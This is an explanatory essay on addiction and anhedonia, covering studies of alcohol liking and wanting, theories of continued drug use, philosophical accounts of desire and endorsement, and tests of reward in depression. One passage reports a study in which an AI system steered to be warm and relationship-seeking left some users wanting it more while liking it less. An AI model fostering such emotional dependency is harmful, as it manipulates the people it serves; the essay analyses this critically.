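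### Evidence that the pleasure lasts

Andrea King, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, asks drinkers how much they like alcohol while they are feeling its effects. Between 2004 and 2006, she and her colleagues recruited 190 people aged 21 to 35. Some were light drinkers and some binged every week, but none had ever been dependent on alcohol. Each person came twice to a laboratory furnished like a living room. On one visit they drank the equivalent of about four or five standard drinks, and on the other they drank a placebo with a trace of alcohol for taste, without knowing which was which. Over the next three hours they rated how much they liked the effects and how much they wanted more. King's team repeated the procedure five and ten years later.

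After ten years, 39 of the 184 people still in the study had an alcohol use disorder, which was mild in about half of them. This group liked alcohol more than the others did at both the first and last tests. The difference in wanting grew over the decade (p = 0.001), and the difference in liking grew too, but that increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.104).

*Neurobiological Models of Alcohol Use Disorder in Humans* (2021), a commentary on the study, stresses that alcohol's rewarding effects did not weaken as symptoms developed. The dose was the same each time, so tolerance to its pleasant effects should have lowered the ratings. King's team also interprets the results as the first long-term evidence in humans that wanting increases in addiction while liking stays the same.

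There are two reasons to be cautious about that second conclusion. First, liking did rise somewhat, and with only 39 people in the crucial group, the study could easily have missed a real increase. A significant rise in wanting and a non-significant rise in liking do not show that wanting rose more than liking. Second, the study measured wanting by asking people whether they would like more of the drink right now. Someone might say yes because they feel the pull of incentive salience, or out of a considered desire, because the evening is going well and they expect another drink to keep it that way.

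King's group has since studied people drinking in their own surroundings. In *Real-Time Assessment of Alcohol Reward, Stimulation, and Negative Affect in Individuals* (2025), 221 drinkers answered questions on their phones during three hours of ordinary drinking, and again during three hours with soft drinks. Of the 221 drinkers, 120 had an alcohol use disorder, and 64 of those had also had a depressive disorder in the past year. Depressed drinkers are a good test of whether people with addiction still enjoy alcohol, because several theories imply that depressed people drink mainly to feel less bad.

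The people with an alcohol use disorder had 8.5 drinks on average, compared with 3.7 for the others. They reported more stimulation and liking than in the soft-drink session, and these effects lasted for most of the three hours. Depression did not reduce them. Alcohol also slightly relieved sadness, stress and anxiety, including in people with neither disorder. Drinkers with a moderate or severe disorder wanted more alcohol than those with a mild one, but their liking increased by a similar amount. This fits Robinson and Berridge's prediction, although it compares different people instead of following the same people as they get worse.

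Some of the extra pleasure may have come from the weekend, because most of the drinking sessions fell between Thursday and Sunday and most of the soft-drink sessions between Monday and Wednesday. The researchers also recruited only people who had no current desire to stop drinking, which ruled out anyone in Marta's position. People who still enjoy alcohol may be less likely to want to stop, so the study may have overrepresented them.

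People can also still enjoy heroin after long use. In one of the brain-scan studies that critics cite against Robinson and Berridge, people who had used the drug for about ten years still got a euphoric high from 50 milligrams injected into a vein.

*Pleasure and addiction* (Kennett, Matthews and Snoek, 2013) reports a more mixed picture from interviews with 69 people about how addiction had affected their lives. The interviewers were philosophers, not clinicians. Many interviewees openly said they enjoyed drugs. One told them, "I love using. I just don't like the shit that comes with it." But people also described getting less pleasure from drugs over the years and increasingly resenting what drug use had done to other things they valued.

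### Why the answers differ

King's drinkers rated one evening's alcohol, while Kennett and colleagues' interviewees looked back over years. Both groups can be right. Suppose Marta could rate how good she feels on a scale from 0 to 100, and that her ratings went like this:

| | First year of use | Sixth year of use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening without cocaine | 50 | 25 |
| Evening with cocaine | 90 | 60 |
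| Improvement from cocaine | 40 | 35 |

If a researcher asks her during the evening how much she likes the effect, she may compare how she feels with how she felt an hour earlier. Her answer will hardly have changed, because the improvement has only fallen from 40 to 35. If an interviewer asks whether cocaine is as good as it used to be, she will compare 60 with 90 and say no. If an experimenter offers her cocaine or an ordinary evening, and she chooses whatever feels better, she will choose cocaine in both years, so the experimenter can't tell from her choice that she has lost 30 points.

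Each method also has its own errors. Ratings during use depend on the dose and the setting, and "I like this effect" can describe relief as well as pleasure. Looking back, people may exaggerate how good the first year was, or blame the drug for everything that followed. The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu argue that stigma also distorts these accounts, because people can expect more sympathy for being helpless than for having enjoyed themselves. That may be true of some people, but many of Kennett and colleagues' interviewees were clearly willing to admit to pleasure. Stigma also probably doesn't explain why Fischman's cocaine users denied feeling a tiny dose, since they had already volunteered to take cocaine in front of researchers.

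Choice tasks can detect preferences that people do not know they have, as Fischman's did, but they do not show what produced the choice. Reaction-time tests avoid direct questions by measuring how quickly people associate a drug with wanting or with liking. Robinson and Berridge cite such tests, including one with smokers, in which the two diverged, although quick associations are not a direct measure of felt pleasure.

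The most convincing study would combine these methods, testing the same people over several years on how they respond to drug cues, how much of the drug they choose to take and how they rate its effect. King's study comes closest, but it did not test responses to cues or let people choose how much to drink.

### Other reasons people keep using

Incentive sensitization competes with at least three other explanations of continued use, and they make different predictions about enjoyment.

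| Explanation | Why use continues | Enjoyment over time |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive sensitization | Cues trigger a growing pull | Stays level or falls |
| Relief of withdrawal and distress | Being without the drug feels worse and worse | Falls until mostly relief is left |
| Habit | Familiar situations set off the action | May rise, fall or stay level |
| Desire for pleasure | The person expects the drug to feel better than the alternatives | Stays high enough to make the drug attractive |

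According to opponent-process theory, the best-known relief theory, a drug produces a pleasant reaction and the body then produces an opposite, unpleasant one to restore balance. With repeated use, the unpleasant reaction grows while the pleasant one stays the same. To illustrate with invented numbers, a first dose might produce a pleasure of 10 and an opposing reaction of 2, leaving the person 8 points better off. If the opposing reaction has grown to 9 years later, the same dose improves things by only 1 point, and the person is left at −9 when it wears off. The neuroscientist George Koob and colleagues have extended this theory, proposing that people with addiction use drugs mainly to escape distress produced by the brain's stress systems.

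King's results are hard to reconcile with that account, because alcohol remained pleasant and relieved little distress. Her team acknowledges that the loss of pleasure might take more than ten years to develop, or might affect only people with severe withdrawal. The phone study does not settle this, because participants had to avoid alcohol earlier in the day, which would have been hard for anyone who needs a drink each morning to stop shaking.

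Relapse is a more general problem for relief theories, because people often return to a drug months after withdrawal has ended. Cocaine withdrawal can also be fairly mild and short. In one study that Robinson and Berridge cite, cocaine users showed no lasting mood disturbance during 28 days of abstinence. Parkinson's patients who want more L-dopa just after taking it are not in withdrawal either. Robinson and Berridge still agree that many people take drugs to avoid feeling ill, and suggest that withdrawal may also directly strengthen the pull of drug cues.

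On the habit account, a situation triggers drug use much as getting into a car triggers reaching for the seat belt. In 1935, the psychologist Edwin Guthrie described telling a visitor that he had just eaten an apple to avoid smoking, when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He had always lit a cigarette after eating, and had done so again without noticing.

A habit can continue whether or not the person enjoys the result, so this account is compatible with both lasting pleasure and its loss. Its weakness is that habits explain routine behaviour, while getting drugs often requires improvisation. Marta, for example, had deleted her dealer's number and had to find another way to buy cocaine within an hour. The neuroscientists Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins have suggested that addictive habits have a special "Must Do!" quality. Robinson and Berridge reply that if this quality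 is a strong urge, the urge explains the compulsion and the habit adds little. Robbins has instead compared this quality to the tics of Tourette's syndrome, which may involve no motivation. That comparison seems to fit lighting a cigarette better than raising money and negotiating with a dealer.

Foddy and Savulescu offer the simpler explanation that people with addiction are pursuing pleasure. In 2010, they described addictions as "strong appetites toward pleasure" that do not differ in kind from other appetites. They accept that a drug may not deliver the pleasure the person hoped for. King's results fit this view well. Even the increase in wanting fits, because Foddy and Savulescu hold that repeating a pleasant experience makes people want it more. So we can't tell which theory is right from a drinker whose wanting rises while their liking stays high.

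George Ainslie and Gene Heyman, who treat addiction as a form of choice, can explain cases in which the pleasure has faded. They argue that heavy drug use also makes other activities less enjoyable, and that people give too little weight to distant rewards. The drug can therefore be less enjoyable than it was and still be the most rewarding thing available that evening, as it is for Marta in the table above.

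Kennett and colleagues object that this claim risks becoming true by definition. If a theorist infers that a drug must have been rewarding because someone took it, no evidence could show otherwise. Foddy and Savulescu avoid the problem by defining pleasure as a conscious sensation that is pleasant, satisfying or enjoyable. But people in Lamb and Fischman's experiments worked for doses that gave them no such sensation, which counts against this account. Foddy and Savulescu could reply that a weak preference in a laboratory is not an addiction. The L-dopa patients are harder for them to explain, because these patients take the drug compulsively, and their dopamine release is related to how much they want the drug but not to how much they like it.

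Each of the four explanations may be right about some people, or about the same person at different times. Someone might drink on Friday for pleasure, on Saturday morning to stop feeling ill, and a month later because they walked past a pub.

### How common is wanting without liking?

Robinson and Berridge suspect that some people with addiction enjoy their drugs as much as ever, others enjoy them slightly less, and only a few get no significant pleasure from them. Nobody has measured how many people with addiction want a drug they do not like at all. Robinson and Berridge's clearest demonstration of wanting something entirely unpleasant comes from rats, and they say only that the same may be possible in a few extreme human cases.

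A percentage does exist for a different kind of repeated experience, talking to an AI system. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,026 British adults to do this for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to versions of the system whose internal activity they had altered to make it warm and eager for a relationship, cold and formal, or something in between.

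After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because people had come to like the warm versions somewhat less and the cold ones more. People's sadness when the conversations ended, which the researchers used as a measure of wanting, rose by about 2 points a week, and faster with the warm versions.

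The researchers then sorted participants by whether each person's liking and wanting had gone up or down:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 44.8% | 23.4% |
| **Wanting fell** | 12.7% | 19.1% |

Kirk and colleagues treat the 23.4 per cent of people who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. But wanting rose in 68.2 per cent of people and liking fell in 42.5 per cent, so about 29 per cent would have shown both changes by chance if the two were unrelated. The actual figure is lower, which means liking and wanting tended to move together. Even small or random changes in the ratings could also put someone in the dependency group.

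The random assignment provides better evidence. For every 20 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more ended up in the dependency group. When the researchers compared emotional conversations with a warm version to political conversations with a cold one, the figure was one in 12. So the AI's design did make this pattern somewhat more common. Whether the pattern resembles addiction is less clear. Feeling sad when a month of conversations ends is different from wanting the next conversation, and most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. The researchers didn't measure dopamine, and people who liked the AI less may still have liked it.

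The evidence suggests that as people develop an addiction, their wanting for the drug often increases more than their liking for it, but probably few stop enjoying it entirely. The evidence for this is strongest in young adults who drink heavily and are not trying to stop. It is much weaker for people like Marta, who have used cocaine for years and want to quit, because researchers have rarely measured their liking and wanting separately over time.

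## Does addiction override what a person endorses?

Marta has sincerely decided to quit cocaine, yet on Friday night she buys some. In doing so, she acts on a desire to use that is also her own. To say that her addiction overrode her goals, we need some reason to think that her desire to stop is more truly hers.

### Desires and values

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, looked for that reason in the desires people have about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have another desire. Frankfurt was mainly interested in second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. For example, a doctor who treats addiction might want to feel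 a craving for a drug so that he can understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it.

Frankfurt imagined three people who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. When he takes the drug, he can truthfully say he does so against his will. The "wanton" may also have conflicting desires, and may reason carefully about how to get the drug, but he does not care which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. In Frankfurt's view, the willing addict's will is not free, because he would act on the craving whatever he preferred. But Frankfurt held that he still takes the drug freely, because he is acting on the desire he wants to act on, and that he may be morally responsible for taking it.

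In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. Suppose Marta wants to use, wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to win. She now has three desires, but we still don't know why the third should have special authority. She might not care whether it wins, just as the wanton does not care about his first-order desires. A fourth desire, about the third, would raise the same problem. Frankfurt had already answered that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire. Watson thought this was either arbitrary or an admission that commitment is what matters. If commitment is what matters, people can commit directly to a course of action, and the levels of desire are unnecessary.

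Watson instead distinguished desiring something from valuing it. A person's values are the principles and ends that they would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", make up a good and defensible life. Valuing something involves some desire for it, but people desire many things without judging them good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, and see nothing good in doing so. More often, people see some value in what they desire but desire it more than they think it deserves. Marta is probably in this position, since cocaine still gives her a little pleasure. For Watson, an action is unfree when the person's own desires prevent them from doing what they most value.

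This fits how Marta decided. She asked whether cocaine was worth what she lost by using it, not which of her desires she would like to act on. But values can be hard to identify. Watson pointed out that someone may feel divorce is wicked because of their upbringing, while seeing no good reason to stay married. Marta's guilt on Saturday therefore doesn't prove that she values abstinence. Metapsychology's *Agency and Answerability*, a review of Watson's essays, reports that Watson later separated what people value from what they care about, and that Frankfurt replied that people do not always need to evaluate their desires. The two accounts agree in Marta's case, because she thinks stopping is worthwhile and also wants to act on her desire to stop.

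### How a craving could bypass judgement

Frankfurt assumed that his addicts always give in. In *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, Holton and Berridge (2013) try to explain why people with addiction often give in but sometimes don't. Richard Holton is a philosopher, and Berridge co-developed the incentive-sensitization theory.

One account of addiction distinguishes considered desires, which rest on beliefs, from cue-triggered wanting, which does not. It proposes that the dopamine a drug releases strengthens the desire for whatever the person is consuming at that moment, without first creating a belief that it is good. Learning later that the drug is harmful, or no longer pleasant, may therefore leave the desire as strong as before.

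Philosophers usually think of desires as things people weigh when deciding what to do, and of intentions as the results of those decisions. A person who intends to catch the 8.15 train, for example, sets off for the station without reconsidering whether to go. Holton and Berridge place cravings somewhere between the two. A craving is more than another consideration to weigh, because it leads fairly directly to action unless something stops it.

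Self-control can stop it. Holton and Berridge treat this as a separate capacity, not as one more desire competing with the rest. Using it takes effort, and stress and tiredness make it harder. They suggest four influences on whether it succeeds:

- How strong it is. The brain regions that support self-control go on developing into a person's mid-twenties.
- How skilfully the person uses it. It helps to decide in advance and then not reopen the question.
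- How much the person wants to stop. Partners, children and careers often give people stronger reasons as they get older.
- What the person believes. Someone who thinks that one more dose won't matter has little reason to resist today, and someone who thinks resistance is hopeless has little reason to try at all.

They conclude that cravings are very hard to resist but not irresistible.

Marta needed an hour and some ingenuity to find cocaine, so she seems to have deliberated. But she could have thought hard about how to get it without considering whether to use it. The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw has similarly suggested that people may habitually select the goal of getting a drug and then pursue it flexibly. The hour still poses some difficulty for Holton and Berridge's account, because Marta had many chances to reconsider, and her craving would have had to stop her from doing so the whole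 time.

Philosophy News' *Reconciling and Manifest and Scientific Images of Addiction* builds on their account and calls these states "hybrid intentions". They control action as intentions do, but they arise without a decision and do not respond to the person's judgement. On this view, how much addiction excuses drug use depends on how close the state comes to compulsion.

### Disease, choice and purpose

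Holton and Berridge wanted a position between seeing addiction as compulsion and seeing it as choice. The debate continues, and the 2026 conference abstract *Does everyone know what addiction is?* describes it as an impasse.

The US National Institute on Drug Abuse officially holds that addiction is a brain disease that makes people use drugs compulsively. Holton and Berridge accept that addiction changes the brain and that people cannot directly control their dopamine systems. But people cannot directly control their visual systems either, and they can still decide what to do about what they see.

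Gene Heyman's choice account of addiction starts from his finding, in population surveys, that most people with addiction recover by their mid-thirties, often with little help. He also found that people who remain addicted often have another psychiatric illness. He argues that people keep using because they neglect the longer-term harms.

Holton and Berridge object that people who have been through withdrawal should then be the least likely to use again, because they know how bad addiction is and no longer need drugs to avoid withdrawal. Yet they are much more likely to take drugs than people who never started. This comparison damages Heyman's view less than it seems to, because people who become addicted may have differed from other people before they ever used drugs, in their genes, troubles or friends. The timing of relapse is harder for him to explain. Relapse often follows a drug cue,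 and a cue such as walking past a bar does not change what Marta knows about cocaine.

In *Craving for drugs* (2024), Hanna Pickard, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, argues that both the compulsion view and its critics have given too little attention to why people crave drugs. She describes three kinds of craving, which can overlap.

Robinson and Berridge's theory explains cue-induced craving, in which the person may be unable to say what they want the drug for. Goal-focused craving is a desire for something the drug does, such as relieving pain, boredom or loneliness. In a study by David Epstein and colleagues, people who used both cocaine and heroin linked cocaine to good moods and good news, and heroin to sadness and anger. People have to learn what a drug can do before they crave it for that effect. Patients who become dependent on opioids in hospital sometimes go home, fall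 ill with withdrawal and think they have flu. They do not crave opioids, because they don't know that opioids would help.

In attachment-based craving, the drug matters to the person much as an old friend or lover would, or they see it as part of who they are. Some homeless heroin users told the anthropologists Philippe Bourgois and Jeff Schonberg that heroin was their "old lady" and that they had been faithful to her for over twenty years.

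These differences affect what it means to override a goal. Someone who takes heroin to escape despair may fully endorse escaping it, and may also endorse keeping their job and their children. Part of their conflict is then between two things they value, rather than between their values and an urge they reject. Finding another way to relieve the despair might help them more than greater self-control.

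Pickard also argues that no craving is irresistible. She imagines someone with a severe alcohol problem who is about to drink a glass of vodka when a trusted friend tells them it contains poison instead. However strong the craving, they will not drink it. This example gives her claim limited support, because a glass without vodka would not satisfy the craving anyway. In her second, better version, the glass has a nine-in-ten chance of containing vodka and a one-in-ten chance of containing poison. She predicts that some people would drink it and others would refuse, with more refusing as the risk rose. If so, people consider the consequences even while they are craving. But her prediction is about an imaginary case, so it needs support from real behaviour.

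People who are trying to quit often relapse, and this can happen even if every craving is resistible. Pickard takes her explanation from the philosopher Chandra Sripada. To resist a craving, a person has to notice it, direct their attention elsewhere and remember their reasons, and they can make a mistake at any of these points. Even a small chance of a mistake matters when cravings are frequent. Suppose Marta has ten cravings a day and a 99 per cent chance of resisting each one, independently of the others. Her chance of getting through a 30-day month without using is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent.

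### How much control do people keep?

Experiments on rats once seemed to show that drugs could remove control completely. Rats with unlimited access to cocaine pressed a lever for it instead of eating and drinking, and 90 per cent of them died within weeks. But they lived alone in bare cages with little else to do, a situation that gave Pickard the title of her 2026 book, *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*

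When Serge Ahmed and his colleagues gave rats a second lever that delivered sweet water, 90 per cent chose the water over the drug. They did so even after their drug use had escalated over a long period, and even when the water required more lever presses. Marco Venniro and colleagues gave rats a choice between the drug and contact with another rat. Almost all chose contact, although they already lived with other rats. They chose the drug only when contact came with an electric shock or after a significant delay.

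Impatience may explain part of this preference. Sweet water arrives within seconds, while an injected drug takes longer to reach its full effect, and delaying both rewards moved the rats' choices toward the drug. These experiments show that rats do not always choose a drug over another reward. But they cannot show whether a drug overrides what an animal endorses, because rats have no considered view about whether they should take drugs.

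People with addiction also respond to alternative rewards. In 2005, Nancy Petry and colleagues tested small prizes with 415 stimulant users at eight American clinics. All received the usual treatment, and about half, chosen at random, could also win prizes for urine samples free of stimulants and alcohol. In the prize group, 19 per cent stayed abstinent for all twelve weeks, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Prizes costing about $200 per person nearly quadrupled the rate, which would be hard to explain if cravings were irresistible. Still, about four in five people in the prize group did not stay abstinent throughout.

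Recovery is common over longer periods. In 2011, Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated from a national survey of American adults that half of those who had been dependent on cocaine were in remission within about five years, and half of those who had been dependent on alcohol within about fourteen. They estimated that 99 per cent of the cocaine group and 91 per cent of the alcohol group would eventually reach remission. These figures are probably too optimistic, because they rely on people's memories and miss those who had died. They also don't show how people stopped. Some may have resisted strong cravings for years, while others' cravings may have faded.

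The most impressive results come from doctors who risk losing their licences. In 2008, Thomas McLellan and colleagues reported on doctors in 16 American state programmes that combine treatment with years of drug testing. Of the 802 doctors with known outcomes, 155 failed the programme. The other 647 returned to work under supervision, and over five years tests detected alcohol or drug misuse in 126 of them. About 65 per cent of the 802 completed the programme without a positive test after returning to work. Holton and Berridge describe airline pilots under similar monitoring as "remarkably good at giving up", though they give no figures. Doctors and pilots have well-paid jobs to protect and good access to treatment, and McLellan's study had no comparison group, so other people might do much worse under the same testing.

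Together, these results are strong evidence against irresistible craving, but much weaker evidence that people can simply do what they think best. A doctor who stays sober because the next test could end her career shows that she can respond to an immediate, certain penalty. She might have valued sobriety just as much the year before and used anyway. A desire can override someone's judgement on a particular evening even if a large enough reward or threat would have stopped them from acting on it.

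### Four versions of the same Friday

The same behaviour can also relate to what a person endorses in different ways, as four hypothetical versions of Marta's Friday show. In each, she passes the bar at eight, feels a craving, and has bought cocaine by nine. A researcher phones her several times to ask how good an idea it is for her to use cocaine that Friday, from 0 (terrible) to 10 (excellent). The last column shows how she would answer if a doctor told her that cocaine was damaging her heart and she believed it.

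| | Thursday | Friday, 8 p.m. | Friday, 9 p.m. | Saturday | After accepting the doctor's warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts against a settled judgement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Judgement shifts under craving | 1 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Denies the harm | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Endorses the use | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

In the first version, Marta thinks throughout that using is a mistake. Even while paying the dealer, she would say, if asked, that she should go home. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia.

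In the second, the craving changes Marta's mind. By nine she thinks that one last time will do no harm, or that she deserves it after a hard week, and on Saturday she cannot believe she thought so. Watson described desires that "color" a person's judgement in this way, but only while the desires last. He distinguished them from ordinary appetites such as hunger. A hungry person thinks eating is a good idea, and still thinks after dinner that hungry people should eat. When Marta isn't craving cocaine, she doesn't think that people who crave it should take it.

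The researcher can tell these two versions apart only by phoning Marta on Friday night, because on Saturday she gives the same answer in both. By then she may sincerely remember knowing all along that it was a mistake. The diagnostic criterion of wanting to cut down and failing does not separate the two versions either.

In the third version, Marta thinks on Thursday, when she is calm, that cocaine is doing her no serious harm. She blames her chest pains on stress and avoids her doctor. Her judgement is steady, but it depends on ignoring evidence she already has. This differs from simple ignorance, in which nobody has told her about the risk. Her judgement fails Watson's test for a value because, although calm, it is self-deceptive.

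In the fourth version, Marta knows what cocaine is doing to her heart, her savings and her sister's patience, and still thinks it is worth taking. Her ratings match those of the Marta in denial until the latter accepts the doctor's warning. But someone in denial may reject the warning, which makes it hard to tell whether she is deceiving herself or weighing the risks differently from her doctor. It would be a mistake to assume denial whenever someone's priorities seem strange.

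Addiction overrides a person's goals in the strict sense only in the first pattern, where the person still holds the contrary judgement as they act. A shift in judgement supports a weaker claim. Marta's craving defeats her long-term goal by changing what she thinks best. Her view on Thursday is not automatically better than her view on Friday night, since people can also misjudge things when they are calm, for example by forgetting how bad they feel without the drug. The best reason to prefer the Thursday view is that she would keep it after remembering both the craving and the consequences. Denial is mainly a failure to face the facts. When a person endorses their drug use, the addiction is not overriding their goals, however strong the craving.

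The evidence for the strict pattern is mostly personal testimony. The philosopher Owen Flanagan has written that he sincerely wanted not to use "and I used. Again and again." His account alone cannot rule out that his judgement changed for a few minutes each time. The Danish writer Tove Ditlevsen described staring in horror into a pharmacy window as a longing for pills that she wanted nothing to do with grew inside her. She describes rejecting the craving while she felt it, but does not describe giving in to it.

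Some evidence suggests that judgement also shifts. In a study by Rita Goldstein and colleagues, people addicted to cocaine rated food and sex as more pleasant or desirable than drugs in general, but reversed the order when they imagined being under the influence. This is only suggestive, because they were imagining the state and because people can find a drug desirable without thinking it wise to take it.

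Holton and Berridge plausibly explain how someone could keep craving a drug while still judging that they shouldn't take it. Animal evidence that wanting can separate from expected pleasure supports part of their explanation. Strict overriding therefore probably happens to some people. How often it happens is unknown, because the trials, surveys and monitoring programmes recorded whether people used drugs but not what they thought they should do at the time.

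## What is lost in anhedonia: enjoyment, wanting or learning?

Daniel says he no longer enjoys anything. He might get no pleasure from eating his breakfast. He might enjoy eating it but not want it beforehand. Or he might enjoy it every morning without learning to expect that he will. A doctor could record any of these as anhedonia, so researchers have developed separate tests of enjoyment, wanting and learning.

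### Sweet tastes and snacks

Tasting sugar is a simple test of immediate enjoyment, because most people like it and it requires no planning or effort. *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research* (2026) describes the sweet-taste test, in which people hold sugar solutions of different strengths in their mouths for five seconds each, spit them out and rate how pleasant they were. If depression weakened liking in general, depressed people should give lower ratings.

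Depressed people often rate sweet tastes as no less pleasant than other people do. Arrondo and colleagues (2015), in *Hedonic and disgust taste perception in borderline personality disorder and depression*, gave juice, bitter quinine and water to 29 women with depression and 27 healthy women, and found no significant difference between the two groups' ratings. *Sucrose Preference Test as a Measure of Anhedonic Behavior* (2022) reports that depressed people tend to rate very sweet solutions as more pleasant than other people do, though less intense.

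These studies are too small to show that liking is intact. Arrondo and colleagues found seven earlier studies of taste in depression, all with few patients. *Taste dysfunction as a predictor of depression in schizophrenia* (2024) pooled pleasantness ratings of sugar solutions from four studies with 222 people. Depressed people's ratings were about half a standard deviation lower, but results varied widely between studies, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to more than a full standard deviation.

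Facial expressions also suggest some loss of enjoyment. In *Factors Affecting Consumer Food Preferences*, 40 people with depression rated a sweet taste much as 40 others did, but face-reading software detected 78 per cent less happiness in their expressions. Researchers judge liking in rats by their facial expressions, so this result is some evidence against the view that depression spares liking. But the depressed group also looked less happy when tasting salty and sour foods, so they may simply show less emotion on their faces.

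In *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression*, Schulz, Klaus and colleagues (2026) asked 52 patients with depression and 51 healthy people to rate how much they wanted and liked snacks such as cookies and raisins, first from pictures, then with the food in front of them, and finally as they tasted it. When they saw only pictures, patients expected to like the snacks as much as the healthy group did, but wanted them about 5 points less on a 100-point scale. Once the food was there, neither wanting nor liking differed significantly between the groups.

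The difference in wanting disappeared mainly because the healthy group's ratings fell by about 6 points when the real food arrived, while the patients' ratings rose by about 1. Schulz and colleagues suggest that healthy people had overestimated the snacks and patients had underestimated them. The initial difference was small and only just statistically significant, and it came mostly from patients with melancholic depression, a form that often includes loss of appetite. There was stronger evidence that patients' liking did not drop when they got the food. In *Altered food liking in depression is driven by macronutrient composition* (2025), 54 patients who rated pictures of food also reported less wanting than 63 healthy people, but not significantly less liking.

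Brain scans are harder to reconcile with the idea that liking is intact in depression. Borsini, Wallis and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing anhedonia*, reviewed 59 imaging studies of depression and found weaker responses in the striatum both when people anticipated rewards and when they received them, for example while listening to their favourite music. But many of the studies used money as the reward, and a response to winning money may reflect surprise or learning as well as pleasure. Borsini and colleagues also classified results as liking or wanting according to how each research team had interpreted its own task. The weaker responses therefore don't show that rewards feel less pleasant to depressed people.

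### What questionnaires measure

Depressed people usually report less pleasure on questionnaires. One of the most common is the Snaith-Hamilton Pleasure Scale, which has 14 items about ordinary pleasures such as a favourite meal. Higher scores mean more anhedonia. In Schulz and colleagues' study, patients averaged 18 points and healthy people averaged 7.

People filling in the questionnaire have to remember or imagine a meal, which is closer to looking at a picture of a snack than to tasting one. Their score may therefore not measure how much pleasure they can feel, although researchers often use it that way. In Schulz and colleagues' study, people with higher scores wanted the snacks less when they saw pictures of them, but did not like them less when they got the food. Schulz and colleagues therefore argue against using the scale to measure the capacity for pleasure. The study tested only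 snacks, and people might answer more accurately about other pleasures.

The Temporal Experience of Pleasure Scale is meant to solve this problem, with separate questions about looking forward to things and enjoying them at the time. Sahni, Frey and McCabe (2025), in *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning*, gave it to 155 people aged 16 to 25 and also asked how much they liked pictures of puppies and how much they wanted to look at them. Scores for looking forward had the same correlation, 0.31, with wanting as with liking. If the two halves of the scale measured different things, the correlation with wanting should have been stronger. Beames and colleagues likewise found little evidence that questionnaires reveal consistent differences between anticipatory and consummatory anhedonia within depression.

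### Good events in daily life

In experience sampling, a phone prompts people several times a day to report what they are doing and how they feel. This way, they do not have to remember a whole fortnight, and researchers can compare a person's mood before and after a good event. Beames and colleagues reviewed 113 articles that used this method to study anhedonia. Most defined anhedonia as reduced enjoyment and covered anticipation less. Their measures varied so much that the results are hard to combine.

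Liu, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional reactivity to daily events in adolescents with clinical depression*, describe two opposing views of how depressed people react to good events. One is that depression blunts emotional reactions in general, so good events should hardly change their mood. The other is that good events improve depressed people's moods more than other people's, an effect psychologists call mood brightening.

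Mood brightening surprised Frank Peeters and colleagues, who first reported it in 2003. Lauren Bylsma and colleagues tested for it again in 2011 with 35 people in a major depressive episode, 26 with milder depression and 38 who had never been depressed. Both depressed groups felt worse in general and rated the events in their lives as less pleasant than the never-depressed group did, but their negative feelings fell more after good events.

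Suppose that a visit from a friend lowers Daniel's bad feeling from 60 to 45 on a scale of 0 to 100, and his neighbour's from 15 to 10. Daniel's mood has improved three times as much, but he still feels far worse than his neighbour did before the visit. Daniel had more room to improve, but Bylsma and colleagues found that differences in people's usual mood did not account for the whole effect.

These results are evidence against the idea that nothing good can affect a depressed person. They are weaker evidence about pleasure, because people may feel less bad through relief or distraction. Daniel could be less miserable during his friend's visit without enjoying it. There is also less evidence on good events than on bad ones because, as *The Roles of Age and Depression in Affective Responsivity* (2026) points out, much of the research on daily mood concerns reactions to stress.

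### Working for rewards

Effort tasks measure what people will do to get a reward. In 2009 the psychologist Michael Treadway and colleagues introduced one of the best known, the Effort Expenditure for Rewards Task. On each trial, a person chooses between an easy task and a hard one. The easy task is to press a button 30 times in 7 seconds with the index finger of their stronger hand, and it always offers a dollar. The hard task is to press 100 times in 21 seconds with the little finger of their weaker hand, for a larger prize that varies by trial. Finishing the task does not guarantee the money, and the screen shows the chance of winning before the person chooses.

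Suppose Daniel can choose between $1.00 for the easy task and $3.50 for the hard one, with a 50 per cent chance of being paid. On average the easy task will earn him 50 cents and the hard one $1.75. The hard task is therefore worth $1.25 more, but it requires 70 more presses. A simple model of his choice is:

value = ρ × (chance of winning × prize) − k × (number of presses)

Here ρ (rho) is how much he cares about the money, and k is how costly each press feels to him. If ρ is 1 and each press feels like losing one cent, he should choose the hard task. Either a higher cost of effort or less interest in the money can change his mind:

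| | Value of easy task | Value of hard task | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1, each press costs 1 cent | 50 − 30 = 20 | 175 − 100 = 75 | Hard |
| ρ = 1, each press costs 2 cents | 50 − 60 = −10 | 175 − 200 = −25 | Easy |
| ρ = 0.5, each press costs 1 cent | 25 − 30 = −5 | 87.5 − 100 = −12.5 | Easy |

We can't tell from one choice which of these changes has happened, but many choices can help, because people are not perfectly consistent. Someone who finds pressing more of an effort should choose the hard task less often overall but still choose it more often when the prize is bigger, whereas the choices of someone who cares less about money should change less as the prize grows.

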